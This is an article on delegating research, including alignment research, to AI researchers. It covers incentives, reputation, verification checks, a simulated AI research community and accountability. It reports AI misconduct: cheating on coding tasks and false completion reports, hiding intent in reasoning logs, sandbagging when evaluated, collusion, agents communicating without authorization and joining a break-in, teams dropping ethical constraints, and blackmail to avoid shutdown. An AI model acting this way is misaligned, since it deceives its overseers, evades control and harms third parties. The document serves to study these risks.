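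A mission attracts scientists who share it because scientists can choose their employers. A model usually works on whatever its user assigns, so its agreement to pursue a mission reveals little. Offering it rewards may not help either. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) gave two models 60 personal-assistant tasks with checkable results. Over 240 runs, putting incentives into the instructions had no detectable effect on success. A policy that allocated resources such as computing to the tasks raised success on the hardest kind from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. These were not research tasks, and 240 runs could miss a small effect, but the results suggest that giving an AI researcher resources would help more than offering it rewards.

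Good mentors are scarce because training one takes decades. If a developer could teach a model the judgement of one excellent scientist, every copy would have it immediately. The copies would also share that scientist's blind spots, whereas a human field contains the students of many teachers.

DARPA's managers get many of their ideas from researchers, who can also tell them when a plan is bad. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an AI system may be reluctant to challenge a request, because it tends to follow instructions and to please. They compare this to aviation, where a large difference in rank can stop junior crew from speaking up. But an AI researcher doesn't depend on a failing project for its next grant, so a manager should find it easier to stop the project.

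A scientist's reputation helps a principal predict how she will behave and gives her a reason to behave well. Reputation also helps predict an AI's behavior, since a model's record is good evidence about its other copies, but it may not give the AI a reason to behave well. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), AI agents lack the "identity friction" that makes human accountability work, because an agent under sanction could copy itself and get new credentials. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes the resulting problem in markets, where an agent that can easily get a new identity can build a good reputation, cheat once for a large gain, and come back as a newcomer.

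### Why errors might go unnoticed

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that delegating research to AI could fail even if the AI researchers are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They consider a plan in which AI researchers help align the next generation of AI, which then helps align the one after. At each step, somebody has to estimate the probability that the new model is not scheming.

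The estimate depends on tasks that have no clear criteria and that people make systematic errors in judging. One such task is deciding what experiments on a safe model imply about a dangerous one, since nobody can release the dangerous model to check the answer.

Another is combining many results. Suppose ten papers suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%.

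Human researchers face both problems. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI would make them worse.

Developers train models partly on human approval. Suppose a model makes ten kinds of mistake and its reviewers notice seven. Training on their approval would tend to remove those seven and leave the other three, so later reviews would find nothing wrong.

AI researchers also make mistakes that people do not expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

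Copies of a model share their training, so they are likely to be wrong about the same things. They can also produce more work than people have time to check, and hurried reviewers miss more mistakes. Eventually some of their arguments may use concepts that no reviewer can follow.

Science usually survives such mistakes because later work exposes them. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an ether, and the field abandoned the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. In alignment, people might not discover that a safety estimate was too optimistic until after they had released a misaligned AI, and by then it could be too late. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI researchers must learn to do these tasks reliably the first time.

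Some of these premises have better evidence than others. Models do sometimes act dishonestly to appear successful. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests from 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. But the testers caught these cases, so the results don't show how many errors go unnoticed. The claim that copies err together rests on argument rather than measurement, though it fits Wen and colleagues' finding that copies without assigned starting points soon converged on a few ideas.

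Scientists also seek approval, and careless methods spread among them unnoticed, so AI would look less bad compared with actual human research than with ideal research. The premise about iteration also applies mainly to alignment. If an AI researcher made a mistake about battery materials, a company would waste some money and find out when the battery failed. For most ill-defined goals, the argument is a reason to expect slower and more expensive correction, which is a much smaller problem than being unable to correct mistakes at all.

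### Starting with what people can judge

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, partly because he aims only for AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Work at that level is easier to check than a superhuman system's, and people could use the AI to do far more research than they could alone.

He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work has a score, such as how well a language model predicts text. Ordinary sciences like biology have no single score, but experiments and mathematics expose many bad ideas. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can do little except think and argue, and they often never agree.

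Much alignment research is ordinary science in this sense. For example, researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code also makes it misbehave in other ways. Carlsmith expects people to judge such work about as well as they judge biology. Experiments on models also run at computer speed, and researchers can examine a model's internals far more easily than those of a living brain.

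The AI researchers could then study how to judge the conceptual work. For instance, they could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could reach those results with its help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which methods, such as having two AIs argue opposite sides, help people find them.

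People can also judge research by what they know of whoever produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect could hardly have invented it. If a model behaved well in thousands of tests on work people can check, they might have grounds to trust it on work they can't. This reasoning fails if the model is scheming and behaves well only where people can check.

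Science's long-run record supports Carlsmith's confidence in ordinary science better than its record on individual papers does. Only about half of the findings in DARPA's SCORE program replicated, and reviewers struggle to rank strong proposals. Science often recovers from its mistakes because independent groups repeat the work, or because somebody needs the result, as BASF needed Ostwald's process. Whoever runs a large group of AI researchers would have to arrange for independent groups to repeat the work and for somebody to need the results.

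The two sides disagree most about whether ordinary research can be separated from the part that needs judgement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a routine search for bad behaviour in a model involves choosing which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results. Carlsmith agrees that somebody must interpret experiments, but expects the interpretations to make further predictions that people can test. He is only cautiously optimistic that this would be enough to produce AI as good as the best human experts. He also accepts that a mistake in a safety assessment could do much more harm than one in most sciences.

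### Checks that work only on AI

Both sides want to test AI researchers on finished research whose results the AIs have not seen. Principals can run several such tests that would be impossible or far too expensive with people.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same AI researcher again from the start | Whether a result came from luck | Its mistakes vary between runs |
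| Give it questions with known answers | How often it is right | It has not seen the answers, and the real question is similar |
| Read the full record of its work | Abandoned experiments and shortcuts | The record is complete, and somebody has time to read it |
| Change its instructions | Whether the conclusion depends on what the principal seems to want | Nothing else changed between the runs |
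| Pay for replications | Whether the result holds up | The replicator does not share the original's faults |

An AI researcher can easily do a project several times from scratch, which a human scientist can't do because she remembers her first attempt. Comparing the runs catches only some errors, though. If a model makes a particular mistake by chance in 10% of runs, three runs will all make it only once in a thousand times. But if the mistake comes from its training, all three will make it, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that the result is correct.

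A scientist who tries many analyses on the same data may report only the one that passed a significance test. Reading an AI researcher's log helps with this problem because the log can include all the analyses it tried, and software can count them.

The log may be less reliable about motives. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which a model trained not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A principal who wants an honest record should therefore be wary of punishing an AI researcher for what it writes there.

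A foundation could easily test whether its AI researchers tell it what it wants to hear by changing their instructions. It could tell half of them that it hopes a drug works, and the other half that it hopes to stop paying for the drug. If the two groups reached different conclusions from the same data, the foundation would learn that it could not rely on either.

Testing a model on questions with known answers works only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that advanced models can detect when someone is evaluating them and can deliberately do worse on tests. These are also questions that people have been able to settle, so a good score is weaker evidence of how the model will do on a question nobody has been able to answer.

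Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, wants to extend such tests to whole communities. Two groups of identical AI researchers could work on the same problems under different rules for review or funding. It is hard to tell what effect the rules have in human institutions, because their members, money and history usually differ too. These experiments could compare person awards with project grants much faster than the NIH could, but the results might not apply to human scientists.

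### A city of AI researchers

One company has already built a scientific community of AI researchers. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, where some ten thousand AI researchers have worked. A few hundred of them are principal investigators, who keep their identity, memory and record from one project to the next. Each investigator who wins a grant directs a group of about a hundred.

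The investigators propose their own projects. A person whom Asaria and colleagues refer to as the mayor issues a call for proposals with a budget, and each investigator in the laboratories that receive it writes a proposal or explains why the work is not worth doing. Three AI judges score the proposals separately, one on whether the method supports the claim, one on whether the work is worth its cost, and one on whether it is bold enough. The best proposals get computing time. Some investigators are "skeptics", who apply for money to replicate or refute other people's results and never communicate with the investigators whose work they check.

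In the first call, the mayor asked for better ways to train language models without suggesting a technique. The early work settled on building a model by enlarging a smaller trained one. One laboratory found a small gain but could not say whether to count the computing used to train the small model. A laboratory not involved in that work then rebuilt the whole process and included that computing in the total. It reported the same quality as training from scratch with about 30% less computing, more than twice the gain in the first paper. Other laboratories have tested the claim and do not all agree, so the mayor has issued another call to settle it.

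Research City's funding encourages checking, which the priority rule discourages among scientists. A laboratory gets its computing time before anyone knows the result, so it loses no money by finding that a claim is false or that somebody else was right.

Asaria and colleagues have also run into new problems. Writing a proposal takes a human scientist weeks, which limits how many she submits, but one small call for proposals in Research City drew almost a hundred. An AI researcher also found another laboratory's experiment on the shared computers, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited the results. The boldness judge gave proposals scores about 12 points lower out of 100 than the other two judges gave the same proposals, and Asaria and colleagues do not yet know whether bold proposals are scarce or that judge is too harsh.

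The results are not yet evidence that this organization works better than a simpler one. Asaria and colleagues have not compared it with a single AI planner, or with AI researchers working without institutions, on the same budget. Nobody outside the project has reviewed the papers. The test was also easier than it sounds, because a language model's prediction error gives a score for measuring progress, and the mayor wrote each new call after reading the laboratories' papers. An open call in a field without such a score would better test whether the institutions can handle an ill-defined goal.

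### Norms, reputations and teams

Research City depends on AI researchers responding to rules and records roughly as scientists do. Experiments in simpler settings suggest that they respond to rules when something enforces them. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI-run companies compete in a simulated market, where they could profit by dividing it between them. The companies colluded severely in 50% of runs, and telling them in writing not to collude did not reliably reduce this. When software monitored the market and applied published penalties, severe collusion fell to 5.6%. Similarly, at many journals that required authors to share data, compliance improved greatly once an editor enforced the rule.

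AI agents can also develop norms that nobody wanted. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests found an unauthorized way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and agreed on shared conventions. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the tests.

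Reputation has had mixed effects on cooperation among AI agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents decided how much to give each other, and each gift doubled in value for the recipient. Donors could see how a recipient had behaved before. Over ten generations, cooperation grew among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not among those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. All three models are now old, so the study mainly shows that a reputation system that works with one model may fail with another.

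*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied AI experts who knew more than their AI customers about what the customers needed. Repeated dealings did little to keep the experts honest, because the customers did not punish dishonesty. Reputation can keep researchers honest only if somebody acts on it, and a principal who can't judge the research may not know when to act.

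Putting AI researchers in teams can also weaken the values their developers trained into them. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude Opus 4.1 agents with teams of them on 12 business and software tasks. The teams did better on the business goals but worse on ethics.

In a summary of the study, Shen and colleagues describe a task in which a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers because that would be predatory, and proposed financial health programs instead. It scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed finding people in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

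Team members worked on narrow parts of the job and dropped any concern that was not in their instructions. Colleagues ignored emails from those who raised ethical objections, then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. A research team could lose scientific constraints in the same way. For example, the member who tunes a method may use data reserved for the final test if nobody tells it about the restriction.

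With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consulting tasks shrank from 0.48 to 0.05, but the gap of 0.14 on a task about recommending news articles did not shrink. OpenAI's models mostly showed little or no gap, though GPT-4.1 scored badly on ethics even when it worked alone. A principal therefore has to test the team as well as its members.

### Who is accountable?

If an AI researcher's paper turns out to be wrong, it may be hard to say who should bear the consequences. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who lets Claude speed up a home internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself and consults AI systems from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the new setup has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, and nobody can say which one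 decided to use that network.

Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to trace each AI action to a person ("thin" identity) and to recognize lasting AI entities with stable goals that it can punish directly ("thick" identity). They propose companies that people own and AIs run, each with a digital certificate that must accompany every official action. The company would own the money and computing power its AIs need, so the AIs would have something to lose.

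Giving AI researchers lasting identities and budgets they could lose might recreate the career concerns that discipline scientists, but it could also recreate the drawbacks of those concerns. An AI researcher that could lose its budget would have a reason to hide its mistakes. Arbel and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Su, who also wants agents with lasting identities, acknowledges that designers would have to limit the agents' incentive to preserve themselves.

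Törnberg prefers to hold the person or organization operating the AI accountable, with records of what each agent did and which model it used. He runs an experimental journal for AI researchers on this principle. Operators earn credits to submit papers by supplying adequate reviews, which also limits how many papers they can submit. He recognizes that they may supply superficial reviews to earn the credits.

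An operator has more reason to check the work when mistakes are likely to come to light. Suppose checking a paper costs 20, an unchecked paper has a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and checking removes any such flaw. If other researchers find one flaw in ten, the operator has a 3% chance of being penalized for an unchecked paper, so checking is worthwhile only if the penalty is more than about 667. If cheap replications exposed half of all flaws, a penalty of 134 would be enough.

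The operator must also still exist when a replication appears. The SCORE replications appeared at least seven years after the original papers, and a small company running AI researchers could easily close in that time. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests requiring AI agents to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might do. That would protect a principal whose agent had disappeared, but an insurer could not set a sensible price without knowing how often AI-made research is wrong.
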